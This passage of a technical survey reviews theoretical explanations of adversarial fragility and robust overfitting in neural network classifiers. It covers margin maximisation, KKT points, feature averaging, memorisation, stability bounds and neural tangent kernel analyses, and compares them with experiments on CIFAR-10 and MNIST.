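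For other attacks, there may be no good time to stop. Suppose Σ is the identity matrix, w₀ = (0.1, 1), and the attacker can use any perturbation with δ₁²/100 + 100δ₂² ≤ 1. The first coordinate can then move by up to 10 and the second by only 0.1. Gradient descent keeps the ratio of the two weights fixed as they grow, so stopping early only gives a scaled-down w₀, and the lowest error under attack along the path is about 0.91. The weights (0, 1) don't use the vulnerable first coordinate and have an error under attack of 0.036, but gradient descent never reaches them. Scetbon and Dohmatob showed that rescaling the data to match such an attack restores the guarantee.

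Donhauser and colleagues studied regression with limited, noise-free data and ℓ₂ attacks that do not change the true answer. With eight times as many coordinates as examples, ε = 0.4 and true weights of length 1, their formula gives the shortest weight vector that fits all the data exactly a squared error of 0.875 without an attack and 1.09 with one. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1 in both cases, which is better than the exact fit under attack. A ridge penalty lowers the error under attack, and stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect.

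Both regression studies use standard training, so they give a reason why stopping early can improve robustness but do not describe robust overfitting itself.

### Comparison with the learning curves

A mismatch between norms cannot be the whole cause of robust overfitting, because it does not explain why the effect also occurs with ℓ₂ attacks. Donhauser and colleagues found almost no benefit from a ridge penalty in a linear simulation with ℓ₂ adversarial training, as the mismatch explanation predicts. The network experiments of Rice and colleagues fit that explanation only partly, since robust overfitting was much weaker with ℓ₂ attacks than with ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 but only slightly weaker on CIFAR-100. The size of the effect is hard to compare between the two norms because their attack radii are not equally demanding.

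The linear simulations also differ from the CIFAR-10 runs in standard test error, which rises along with robust error in the simulations but fell slightly in the networks. Training that puts weight on useless coordinates should harm predictions on unmodified inputs too, so the networks must have learned something late in training that helped on unmodified images but not under attack.

The proofs also do not reproduce the sharp turn after the learning rate drops. In the linear model, the direction of the weights changes gradually and, as Feng and Paudice showed, very slowly. Lowering the step size of full-batch gradient descent slows this change further. In their simulation, Donhauser and colleagues instead doubled the step size repeatedly to get closer to the final solution.

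The linear proofs also leave out the noise from small-batch updates, which may keep a network from fitting individual images until the learning rate drops. Tsilivis and colleagues hypothesise that an optimiser's bias may take effect only late in adversarial training and so cause or weaken robust overfitting.

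## Margin maximisation in networks and why it need not give robustness

A network's normalised margin grows during training, but unlike a linear classifier's, it is not the distance to the decision boundary. For some kinds of data, theorists have proved that gradient descent approaches solutions that are easy to fool, even though robust networks exist.

### The theorem for homogeneous networks

The central result comes from Lyu and Li, with an addition by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky in 2020. It concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a homogeneous network with the exponential or logistic loss. Suppose that the training loss at some point becomes so small that every example must be classified correctly. From then on, the loss tends to zero and the weights θ grow without limit. Their direction θ/‖θ‖ converges to that of a KKT point of the problem

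minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to m(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

where m is the output margin. Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights keep returning to is of this kind, and Ji and Telgarsky proved that the weights settle on a single direction. Solving the problem exactly would give the largest possible normalised margin, because the shortest weights with a smallest output margin of 1 also have the largest output margin for their length.

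A KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution:

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ ∇_θ m(xᵢ, yᵢ), with λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless m(xᵢ, yᵢ) = 1

The weights are a combination of the gradients of the smallest output margins. To first order, no change can shorten the weights without pushing one of those margins below 1. In a linear model the gradients are the examples, so the KKT conditions describe the support vector machine, and any point that satisfies them is optimal. In a network the constraints are not convex, so a KKT point can have a much smaller normalised margin than the best solution.

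To prove that training increases the margin, Lyu and Li tracked a smoothed version of it, ln(1/L)/‖θ‖ᵏ, where L is the sum of the exponential losses and k is the power with which outputs scale. With n examples, it differs from the normalised margin by at most ln n/‖θ‖ᵏ, which vanishes as the weights grow. They separated changes in the length of θ from changes in its direction. Once the data are fitted, the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever θ changes direction. The length of θ grows only like (ln t)^(1/k), where t is training time, so it grows more slowly in deeper networks.

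### A margin in parameter space

Margin maximisation minimises the size of the weights, subject to a constraint on the output margins at the training examples. Neither the weight size nor the output margins measure how far an input must move to change the prediction. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which a network with smaller weights is less robust than one with larger weights.

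The table compares three two-layer ReLU networks on 100 training points in 100 dimensions. Each point lies on its own coordinate axis at distance 10 from the origin, and half the points belong to each class. All three networks give every point an output margin of exactly 1. The first two are from Vardi and colleagues. The third has one neuron per class, which sums the inputs along that class's axes. The weight norms are the smallest obtainable by shifting scale between the two layers, which doesn't change a network's output.

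| Network | ‖θ‖² | Normalised margin | ℓ₂ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with a threshold | 204 | 0.005 | 5.0 |
| One neuron per point, no threshold | 20 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| One neuron per class | 2.8 | 0.35 | 1.0 |

The network with the largest normalised margin is the least robust. Each neuron corresponds to one training point, and a threshold, set by a negative bias, keeps the neuron inactive until the input is halfway to that point. Any perturbation shorter than 5 therefore affects only one neuron. Without the threshold, every training point lies exactly where the neurons for all the other points switch on, so a small perturbation can activate all 50 neurons of the opposite class at once.

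The network with one neuron per point and no threshold also shows that a KKT point need not be optimal. If the model has no bias terms, this network satisfies the KKT conditions, but its normalised margin is only one seventh as large as that of the network with one neuron per class. The robust network cannot be a KKT point, because the KKT conditions give a positive bias to a neuron that is active only on its own example, while the threshold requires a negative bias.

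### Proofs that every KKT point is fragile

Vardi and colleagues proved that for two-layer ReLU networks and nearly perpendicular training points, every KKT point is fragile. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result from training points to test points by assuming that the data are clustered. In the table, d is the number of input coordinates, and the perturbation sizes are ℓ₂ lengths. The last row assumes that each class contains at least a fixed share of the points or clusters.

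| | Vardi and colleagues | Frei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | m points of length √d | K clusters with centres of length √d |
| Main condition | m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest inner product between two points, in absolute value | Nearly perpendicular centres, and at least K ln² d training examples |
| Examples covered | Training | Test |
| Some network withstands | Order √d | √d/8 |
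| Every KKT point fails at | Order √(d/m) | Order √(d/K) |

If the training points are exactly perpendicular, m can be as large as (d + 1)/3. With m that large, a perturbation of bounded length fools the network however large d is, while a robust network would withstand perturbations whose length grows like √d. For random points on a sphere, m can be of order √d/ln d, and a perturbation of length roughly d^(1/4) is enough to fool the network.

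The attack moves each example against its own class along the vector Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. Vardi and colleagues first show that every training example has an output margin of exactly 1. Moving a positive example along the attack direction raises the input of every neuron with a negative output weight, without raising the input of any neuron with a positive one. Some of the negative-weight neurons may start inactive, but the KKT conditions keep their inputs from being far below zero, so a short move brings them all to the point of activating. A second short move then lowers the output from 1 to −1 or below.

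The same vector works for every training example, up to its sign, and for every KKT point. Real adversarial perturbations likewise often work on many images and transfer between networks. The result also holds for any number of neurons, so widening the network does not help.

Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with random labels in up to 1,000 dimensions, raising the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. Perturbations far smaller than √d in the predicted direction changed the networks' classifications, even when there were many more points than dimensions. They changed the classification of every example whose output margin was within 10% of the smallest, and these examples made up at least 92% of the data. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons had almost no effect.

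Frei and colleagues also proved that in their setting every KKT point classifies almost all test examples correctly, so the weakness cannot be detected from accuracy on unmodified inputs. However, their conditions are demanding. If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1 and the centres are exactly perpendicular, their inequality requires about 1.4 million coordinates for two clusters. With much tighter clusters, of radius about 1, the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image are enough for nine clusters. The bound on the perturbation also contains an unspecified constant, so the theorem describes how fragility grows with the number of clusters but does not predict the size of the perturbation for a particular network.

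### Averaging the clusters

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that when gradient descent trains a network on such data, each neuron's weights approach a multiple of the sum of all the cluster centres in one class. The network learns the label that the clusters in a class share, but does not tell those clusters apart.

We can calculate the effect on robustness by rescaling the data so that the K centres are perpendicular vectors of length 1, with half in each class, and ignoring the noise. Suppose K = 100 and the input is a positive centre. The averaging neuron for the positive class outputs 1, and the one for the negative class outputs 0. An attacker subtracts 0.01 along each of the 50 positive centres and adds 0.01 along each of the 50 negative ones. The positive neuron's output falls to 0.5 and the negative one's rises to 0.5, so the classes tie. The perturbation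 has length 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. In general, the distance to the boundary is 1/√K.

If each cluster instead has its own neuron, with a threshold at half the distance to its centre, spreading a small perturbation over many clusters no longer has an effect, because the other clusters' neurons stay inactive. The attacker must reduce the input's component along the cluster's own direction by 0.5 to bring the output to zero, whatever the value of K.

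| Network | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging neurons | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, no threshold | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, with threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Largest possible for any classifier | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Separate neurons are therefore not enough on their own. Without a threshold, the attacker can still add up small contributions from all the other class's clusters, so the distance shrinks almost as fast as with averaging.

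In the table, averaging reduces the distance to slightly less than half of the best possible value when there are ten clusters. Real image classifiers fail at distances far smaller than half the gap between classes, so averaging could account for most of their fragility only if they combine hundreds or thousands of separate features.

Unlike the KKT results, the theorem of Li, Pan and colleagues applies after a finite number of steps. Averaging sets in after a number of steps of order 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and lasts for a number of steps at least exponential in roughly √K. During this period, accuracy on unmodified inputs is nearly perfect, and robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/K), in the original scale, is nearly zero. The proof requires small initial weights, a fixed second layer and at least on the order of K¹⁰ coordinates. For ten clusters, that is about ten billion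 coordinates, ignoring constants. In the paper's simulation, averaging appeared with ten clusters and 3,072 coordinates, so the true requirement is probably much weaker.

### Finer labels

If a network averages clusters because they share a label, giving each cluster its own label should prevent the averaging, and Li, Pan and colleagues proved that it does in their setting. They trained a network to predict the cluster, then built a two-class classifier by subtracting the total probability of the negative clusters from that of the positive ones. Gradient descent aligned each neuron with a single centre, and the two-class classifier withstood perturbations of order √d. The network needs no thresholds because the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, suppresses the small scores of the other clusters.

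Finer labels steer gradient descent towards a robust solution, but a network can fit them without being robust. The researchers constructed another network that predicts every cluster correctly while still mixing in the average of the cluster's class, and a perturbation of order √(d/K) is enough to change its prediction.

They tested the idea with a ResNet-18 on two tasks, separating odd from even digits in MNIST and the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. One network learned the two-class labels directly. The other learned the original ten classes, and they combined its scores into a two-class prediction. Under ℓ₂ PGD attacks of increasing radius, the ten-class network had higher robust accuracy on both datasets and on artificial clusters.

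In a separate experiment, they replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18 that already classified CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network. With two labels, each neuron aligned about equally with all five classes that shared its label, while with ten labels, each group of neurons aligned mainly with one class. This matches the theory closely, but the earlier layers came from a trained classifier and probably separated the classes already. Finer labels also can't replace adversarial training, since networks trained in the standard way on all ten CIFAR-10 classes still have almost no robust accuracy at the usual radius.

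### Activations that favour single clusters

Changing the activation function can have the same effect as changing the labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version. A neuron with weights w then outputs

ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length 1, it equals the ReLU output multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between w and x. With p = 3, a neuron at 60 degrees from such an input outputs a quarter of its ReLU value.

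This suppresses the small contributions that an attacker could otherwise add up. Suppose the attacker adds b along each of n negative centres. With p = 1, the contributions total nb, so spreading a perturbation of fixed length over more centres strengthens the attack. With p = 3, they total nb³, so spreading the perturbation weakens the attack. The best attack is then to move halfway towards a single centre of the other class, which takes a perturbation of length √2/2 ≈ 0.71, the largest distance in the table above.

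The activation also changes which solution training finds. With very small initial weights, the neurons first turn while staying short, and then grow. During the turning phase, a positive neuron moves towards a weighted sum of the positive centres that activate it, where each centre's weight is cos^(p−1) of its angle to the neuron. Take a neuron at (0.8, 0.6) between positive centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1). With p = 1, it is pulled towards (1, 1), the direction of the centres' average. With p = 2, the pull is towards (0.8, 0.6), so the neuron stays put. With p = 3, the pull is towards (0.64, 0.36), which is closer to the first centre, and the neuron keeps turning until it reaches that centre.

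In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, ordinary ReLU networks learned the two class averages, and networks with p = 3 learned all ten cluster centres. Min and Vidal also trained networks to separate odd from even digits on MNIST. As p increased, the networks became more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on unmodified images. The theory does not directly explain the gain in robustness, because the neurons did not learn individual digits. Robustness also increased with p when the networks classified features that a pretrained model had extracted from Caltech256 photographs.

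Min and Vidal had only conjectured which solutions training reaches. Li, Pan and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for p = 1, and Min and Vidal (2025) proved it for p > 2 in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. The data come from a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which is a set of clusters with normally distributed noise. The paper shows that no classifier can reliably withstand a perturbation of √2/2 on such data, and that standard training with the polynomial activation comes arbitrarily close to this limit when the clusters are tight enough. The proof assumes the squared error, small initial weights and the same number of examples from each cluster.

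In the simulation with 20 clusters, neither adding layers to a ReLU network nor switching to the smooth tanh activation gave comparable robustness. So standard training can produce the most robust classifier possible without adversarial examples, but only if the activation suits the data. A different activation might be better for data without perpendicular clusters.

### Why the boundary reaches the best position so slowly

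Even if the final solution is robust, training may not get there in any reasonable time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two neurons and one input coordinate,

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

The task is to separate a positive example at 1 from a negative one at −1. The best boundary is at 0, where both input margins are 1. Here all KKT points lie in a single direction, which gives this boundary. Gradient descent with a small constant step size converges to it in the limit, but for almost every starting point the shortfall in the minimum margin shrinks only like 1/ln t.

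The reason is simple once each neuron is active on only one of the two examples. The boundary is then where the two neurons cancel:

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

Because the positive example is at x = 1, every step adds the same amount to w₁ and b₁, so w₁ − b₁ stays constant. Similarly, w₂ + b₂ stays constant. Let S be the sum of these two constants. The example with the smaller output margin has the larger gradient, so the output margins w₁ + b₁ and b₂ − w₂ become equal over time. The numerator b₂ − b₁ therefore approaches S/2. Training never removes the initial imbalance between the neurons and can only reduce its effect by enlarging the denominator, which grows like ln t, as the weights of a linear classifier do.

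We can follow the boundary exactly when the steps are small. In the table, training starts from w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.4 and zero biases, and time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

| Time | Boundary x* | Minimum margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 10⁶ | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10¹² | 0.04 | 0.96 |

When the biases are initialised to zero, the boundary starts in the best position. Training moves it away quickly and then brings it back very slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that this happens with a fixed positive probability under a standard random initialisation of the weights.

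They also ran 10,000 simulations, of which 2,368 learned to classify both examples. In about a tenth of the successful runs, the numerator approached a value of at least 1. To bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position in those runs, the denominator would have to reach about 100, which would take on the order of 10⁴³ steps.

Smorodinsky and colleagues consider it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster, since the same two-neuron dynamics can occur inside them. This is plausible but not proved, and a larger network could have other ways of moving its boundary. Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, which makes the weights grow faster, but Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps can overshoot and permanently switch off neurons.

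Because convergence is so slow, the limit is a poor guide to ordinary training runs. After a few hundred epochs, a network's decision boundary may still depend heavily on its initial weights. The pessimistic results about KKT points may not apply either, because a network far from its limit need not share the limit's weaknesses.

### Decline over time or a poor end point

The proofs by Vardi, Frei and their colleagues describe where training ends, so a fragile end point implies a decline only if the network was more robust earlier. Their results hold from any starting point that fits the data, including the robust networks they constructed. If one scales up the weights of such a network until its training loss is small enough and then continues with standard gradient flow, the weights still converge to a KKT direction and the robustness is lost. The theorems give no estimate of how long this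 takes.

For networks that start from small random weights, the theory suggests early fragility instead. The neurons turn towards the class averages at the beginning of training, and Li, Pan and colleagues proved that they stay there for a very long time. Robustness should therefore be poor almost as soon as the network classifies the data correctly, with no long decline afterwards. Mickisch and colleagues, however, measured a long decline in deep networks.

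In the two-neuron network, the minimum margin falls and then recovers. This resembles the pattern that could reconcile the studies finding shrinking distances with those finding growth. But the average distance stays at 1, because as the boundary moves from 0 to 0.19, it gets closer to the positive example and farther from the negative one by the same amount. Of the models considered so far, only the linear one accounts for a falling average.

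None of these results explains robust overfitting. They concern standard training, and in the clustered data the same perturbation fools the network on both training and test examples, so there is no gap between training and test robustness. The results also do not imply that a growing normalised margin is harmful in general, since both the margin and robustness grew in Lyu and Li's MNIST runs. Whether they increase together depends on the data and the architecture.

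## Theories of memorisation and instability in adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks often stay accurate on unmodified test images while failing on many attacked ones. Li and Li prove in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2025; first version 2023) that adversarial training can produce this combination in a small convolutional network. The network learns the true feature just well enough to classify unmodified inputs, and withstands attacks on its training examples by memorising them.

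### Partial learning and memorised noise

Each input in their model consists of several patches with d coordinates each. One patch holds the signal αyw, where y is the label (1 or −1), w is a fixed direction of length 1 and α is the signal strength. The other patches hold random noise perpendicular to w, with standard deviation σ. In a photograph of a cat, the signal might be the whiskers and the noise the background. The network applies filters v₁, …, v_m to every patch X[j] and, apart from a constant factor, outputs

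f(X) = Σᵣ Σⱼ (vᵣ·X[j])^q

where q is an odd number, at least 3. During training, the attack can change only the strength of the signal, and its radius is slightly smaller than α.

The filters first align with the signal, until the network classifies unmodified examples correctly. After that, training on perturbed examples hardly strengthens this alignment, because the attack shrinks the signal's contributions to the output and the gradient. If q = 3 and the attack removes 90% of the signal, both contributions fall to a thousandth. But the loss on perturbed examples is still high, and the network can lower it by using the noise, which the attack leaves untouched. In the last phase, the filters align with the noise of individual training examples until the network classifies all of them correctly under attack.

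New examples contain different noise, so the memorised patterns don't help on them. At the end of training, standard test error and robust training error are close to zero, while robust test error is at least about 50%. For q = 3, memorising the noise takes roughly N(α/(σ√d))³ times as long as learning the signal, where N is the number of training examples and σ√d is the typical length of a noise patch. This factor grows with N, so more data delays memorisation.

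Li and Li simulated this with 20 training examples. The network reached 100% robust training accuracy and 98.5% standard test accuracy, but only 17.5% robust test accuracy. However, the attack radius was 10, equal to the signal strength, so an attacker could erase the signal completely and no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust test accuracy. The simulation therefore shows that the network memorised its training data, but not that it missed a robust solution.

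The theorem also assumes that the training loss includes some unmodified examples, which plain adversarial training does not use. More importantly, it explains a gap between training and test robustness but not a decline in test robustness, because it does not show that robust test accuracy is ever high.

### Examples that a network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung changed the model so that it does produce a decline. Most training examples carry a feature u that the network can learn, but a few carry a feature v that it cannot, because its filters must stay perpendicular to v throughout training. The attack weakens the features but leaves enough of u for the network to classify perturbed examples.

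If every training example carries u, adversarial training learns u, the memorised noise stays negligible and robust test error tends to zero. If a few examples carry v, the network still learns u first. Examples with u then contribute little to the gradient, but those with v still have a high loss, which the network can reduce only by memorising their noise. Robust test error reaches 50% or more, even on new examples that carry u. The error is high on these examples because the memorised noise gives the attacker a pattern to add to any input, and the network's response to that pattern can outweigh its response to u.

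In the theory, the network learns u long before it memorises the noise, so robust test accuracy rises and then falls. The theory also suggests why a larger network can lose as much robustness as a smaller one despite having fewer unlearnable images. In the theorem, a small constant number of unlearnable examples is enough to cause the loss, however large the training set.

The same model explains why adversarial distillation, or training on a robust teacher's soft labels, can fail. If the teacher can use v, it is confident about the examples that carry it, so the student memorises their noise, as it would with one-hot labels. If the teacher cannot use v, it gives each class a probability of 50% on these examples, which the student can match without fitting them. The confident teacher can therefore make distillation fail even though it classifies at least as well as the other teacher and may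 well be more robust.

To test this on CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable training images with unlearnable ones. Replacing more images worsened robust overfitting in plain adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but robust test accuracy stayed stable with an uncertain teacher. They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods, measuring each teacher's uncertainty by its entropy on the unlearnable images, which can be at most 2.30 for ten classes. Students lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy after their peak when the teacher's entropy was 0.06, compared with 0.5 points when it was 1.88.

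These experiments support the role of unlearnable examples in robust overfitting, but the theory assumes that the network cannot use v and doesn't explain what makes an example unlearnable. The theorem is also all-or-nothing, whereas robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 grew gradually with the share of unlearnable images.

### How large a robust network has to be

Li and Li give another reason to expect memorisation, which is that it needs far fewer weights than robustness on new data might. Take any network f that classifies unmodified inputs well but is not robust, and define

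g(X) = yᵢ if X is within the attack radius of a training input xᵢ, and f(X) otherwise

The classifier g withstands every attack on the training set but is about as fragile as f on new inputs. A ReLU network can approximate g with roughly ND more weights than f, where D is the number of input coordinates. By contrast, Li and Li prove that for some data distributions, any network with low robust test error needs a number of weights exponential in D.

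For CIFAR-10, ND is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. That lies between the sizes of the two transformers that Yan and colleagues trained, although the estimate ignores constants. The exponential requirement is a worst case, and nobody has shown that it applies to photographs. The existence of g also doesn't mean that training finds it.

Li and Li found that increasing the width factor of a Wide ResNet from 1 to 10 raised its robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.2% to 99.6%. The gap between robust training and test accuracy stayed large as width increased and narrowed only in the largest networks. On MNIST, small networks that could learn the digits with standard training gave every image the same label after adversarial training, so fitting perturbed images takes more capacity than fitting unmodified ones.

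Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's law of robustness also concerns network size. It states that, for certain data distributions, a network can smoothly fit n noisy examples, each with d coordinates, only if it has far more than nd weights. "Smoothly" here means with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. The law describes how steep a function must be to fit its training data, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how this relates to robustness on test data.

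More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for regression with squared error. Let R be the loss on unmodified training data, L the Lipschitz constant, ρ the attack radius and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. An attack can change the output by at most Lρ, so the robust training loss is at most (√R + Lρ)². No model can have a test loss below σ². Hence

robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

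With σ² = 0.25, a perfect fit and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24. This bound doesn't explain robust overfitting well, because the guaranteed gap shrinks as the radius ρ grows from zero. Fitting noise ordinarily produces such a gap, and smoothness only ensures that an attack on the training data cannot close it.

More and colleagues then use the gap to derive a lower bound on L. When they consider all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they recover a known bound of order n^(1/d), which holds for any bounded data. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is only about 1.004, so the law barely constrains L without further assumptions about the data. For functions with a small robust loss, their bound also depends on the attack radius, but not directly on the number of weights.

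### Stability

*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) points out that bounds based on the size of a class of functions cannot distinguish between training algorithms. They also cannot distinguish an early checkpoint from a late one. Stability analysis can do both because it follows the algorithm step by step. It measures how much the trained network would change if one training example were replaced. If the replacement changes the expected loss on every input by at most a given amount, the average gap between training and test loss cannot exceed that amount.

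Xiao, Fan and colleagues argue in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) that attacks make training less stable because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to the other side of the allowed ball, which makes the gradient jump. For a linear classifier with one weight w, the adversarial logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−wz + ε|w|)), where z is the input times its label and ε is the attack radius. Its slope is −(z + ε)/2 just below w = 0 and −(z − ε)/2 just above, a jump of ε. In general, the jump is at most 2L_zε, where L_z limits how quickly the gradient with respect to the weights changes with the input.

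Two training runs that differ in one example can drift apart by a little at every such jump. For a loss that is convex in the weights, Xiao and colleagues bound the excess test loss, meaning the amount above the lowest loss the model could achieve, by

2L·L_z·ε·αT + 2L²αT/n + D²/(αT) + L²α

Here α is the step size, T the number of steps, n the number of training examples, L a limit on how fast the loss changes with the weights, and D the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. The first term is the error that the attacks add. The second is the usual gap between training and test loss, which shrinks with more data. The third is the error that remains because training is unfinished, and the last comes from the noise of individual steps.

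As training continues, the third term shrinks while the first two grow, so the bound falls and then rises. It is lowest at

T* = D / (α√(2L·L_z·ε + 2L²/n))

If L, L_z and D are all 1, α is 0.01 and n is 50,000, the best stopping time is about 15,800 steps for standard training and about 400 for adversarial training with a radius of 8/255. These numbers aren't realistic, but they show how much the attack term can shorten the best stopping time.

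Xiao and colleagues trained networks at a constant learning rate of 0.01 with five perturbation radii from 2/255 to 10/255. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, as the bound suggests. An earlier stability bound was the same at every radius, even zero. Xiao and colleagues also proved that averaging the weights over training halves the part of their bound that grows with time. This is compatible with the finding that averaging raises peak robust test accuracy but does not prevent its decline.

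Two other observations conflict with the bound. The attack term does not depend on n, so in the example above, ten times as much data would leave the best stopping time at about 400 steps. In practice, adding enough generated images largely removes robust overfitting. The bound also grows with the sum of the step sizes. In the usual 200-epoch schedule, about 95% of that sum accumulates before the learning rate first drops, yet robust test accuracy improves during most of that period and declines afterwards.

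An upper bound can also rise when the test loss does not. To show that instability is real, Xiao and colleagues construct losses for which the weights of two runs separate by at least order εα√T, but this is a worst case over losses and datasets. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that uniform stability ignores the distribution of the data. Uniform stability therefore cannot explain why networks trained only on clear images showed no robust overfitting.

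In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues use a related bound to compare training methods. Part of its extra term does not depend on the attack radius, so the term does not vanish when the radius is zero. This makes their version less suited to explaining why the effect appears in adversarial training but not in standard training.

### Very wide networks

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, set out to explain why a network loses robustness it has already gained, which Li and Li's theorem does not. They study networks so wide that each weight barely moves during training. Such a network behaves like its linearised version, in which the output is a linear function of the changes in the weights:

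f(x) = f₀(x) + ∇_θf₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where f₀ is the untrained network and θ₀ its weights. The linearised network is still a nonlinear function of the input x, but one can solve its training exactly. With squared error and averaged over random starting weights, standard training for time t gives

f_t(x) = k(x)·K⁻¹·(I − e^(−Kt))·y

The matrix K, known as the neural tangent kernel, contains the inner products between the weight gradients of every pair of training examples. The vector k(x) contains the same products between x and each training example, and y contains the labels.

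Adversarial training changes this formula only by replacing t with a diagonal matrix Ξ(t), which gives each training example its own effective training time. The attack increases an example's error, so training corrects it faster, and a stronger attack makes the effective time increase faster. Suppose K is the identity matrix, so that the examples do not affect one another, and effective time increases at rate 1 for one example and rate 2 for another. At t = 1, the network has fitted 63% of the first label and 86% of the second. At t = 10, it has fitted more than 99.99% of both.

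Once all the clocks have run long enough, the exponential term vanishes and the output is k(x)·K⁻¹·y, exactly as in standard training. Adversarial training therefore affects the order in which the network fits its examples, but not its final output. Fu and Wang argue that this is why robustness fades and why early stopping preserves it. The proof assumes small perturbations, which ensures that no clock falls infinitely far behind the fastest one.

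The fading depends on the model of the attack, in which the perturbation follows the gradient of the loss for a fixed time instead of being limited to a fixed radius. For squared error, this gradient is proportional to the remaining error, so the perturbation shrinks to zero as the network fits its data, unless the attack's own learning rate keeps growing. PGD with sign steps, by contrast, keeps perturbing the images by up to the full radius. The formula also evaluates the weight gradients at the unmodified training inputs, even when the network trains on perturbed ones.

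The prediction also conflicts with the continued rise in robust training accuracy during robust overfitting. A network that ended up like a standard network would eventually lose its robustness on the training images too.

To test the theory, Fu and Wang built infinitely wide networks from CIFAR-10 images and chose the clock settings that gave the best robustness on 2,000 held-out images. The table gives robust test accuracy for networks with five fully connected layers or five convolutional layers. Each method used 12,000 images in total.

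| Network and ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary width, adversarial training (%) | Infinite width, standard training (%) | Infinite width, chosen clocks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4/255 | 28.7 | 16.2 | 29.0 |
| Fully connected, 8/255 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
| Convolutional, 4/255 | 20.1 | 8.0 | 30.5 |
| Convolutional, 8/255 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 23.5 |

Fitting some examples less completely than others can therefore make a network much more robust. This is a form of per-example early stopping, like the method of Yu, Han and colleagues. But the clock settings came from a search on held-out images, so the experiment does not show that ordinary adversarial training produces such settings or that they fade.

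### Margins on adversarial examples

A theorem about homogeneous networks leads to a different end point. Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the margin theorem for standard training to several attacks, including PGD and FGSM. They proved that under gradient flow, the direction of the weights converges to that of a KKT point of a problem that maximises the margin on adversarial examples. In the notation used for standard training, the problem is

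minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to m(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

where δᵢ is the perturbation that the attack finds for the current weights. For deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions, the limit is the max-margin direction of the original data. Li, Fang and colleagues had found the same limit for ordinary linear models under ℓ₂ attacks.

If a nonlinear network satisfies these constraints, it withstands the attack on every training example. This agrees with the rise in robust training accuracy and contradicts the idea that the effect of adversarial training fades completely. The two theories can differ because they concern different losses and attacks. FGSM, for example, perturbs an input by the full radius no matter how small the loss becomes.

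Lyu and Zhu's theorem covers only the training side of robust overfitting, because its constraints do not involve test examples. Tsilivis and colleagues found that two optimisers can both reach 100% robust training accuracy but differ in robust test accuracy. As in standard training, a KKT point need not have the largest possible margin, and convergence may take far longer than any practical training run.

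### Predictions and observations

The table compares the theories with four features of robust overfitting in experiments.

| Theory | Course of robust test performance | Larger attack radius | Wider network | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Improves, then worsens | Stronger effect up to about 10/255 | Effect persists | Weakens the effect |
| Li and Li | Poor at the end, no earlier peak | Requires a radius close to the signal strength | Effect persists | Delays memorisation |
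| Lee and Chung | Improves, then worsens | No clear prediction | Persists if a few examples stay unlearnable | Delays memorisation |
| More and colleagues | No prediction | Guaranteed gap shrinks | No direct dependence | Guaranteed gap unchanged |
| Xiao and colleagues | Bound improves, then worsens | Bound grows | No clear prediction | Almost no benefit |
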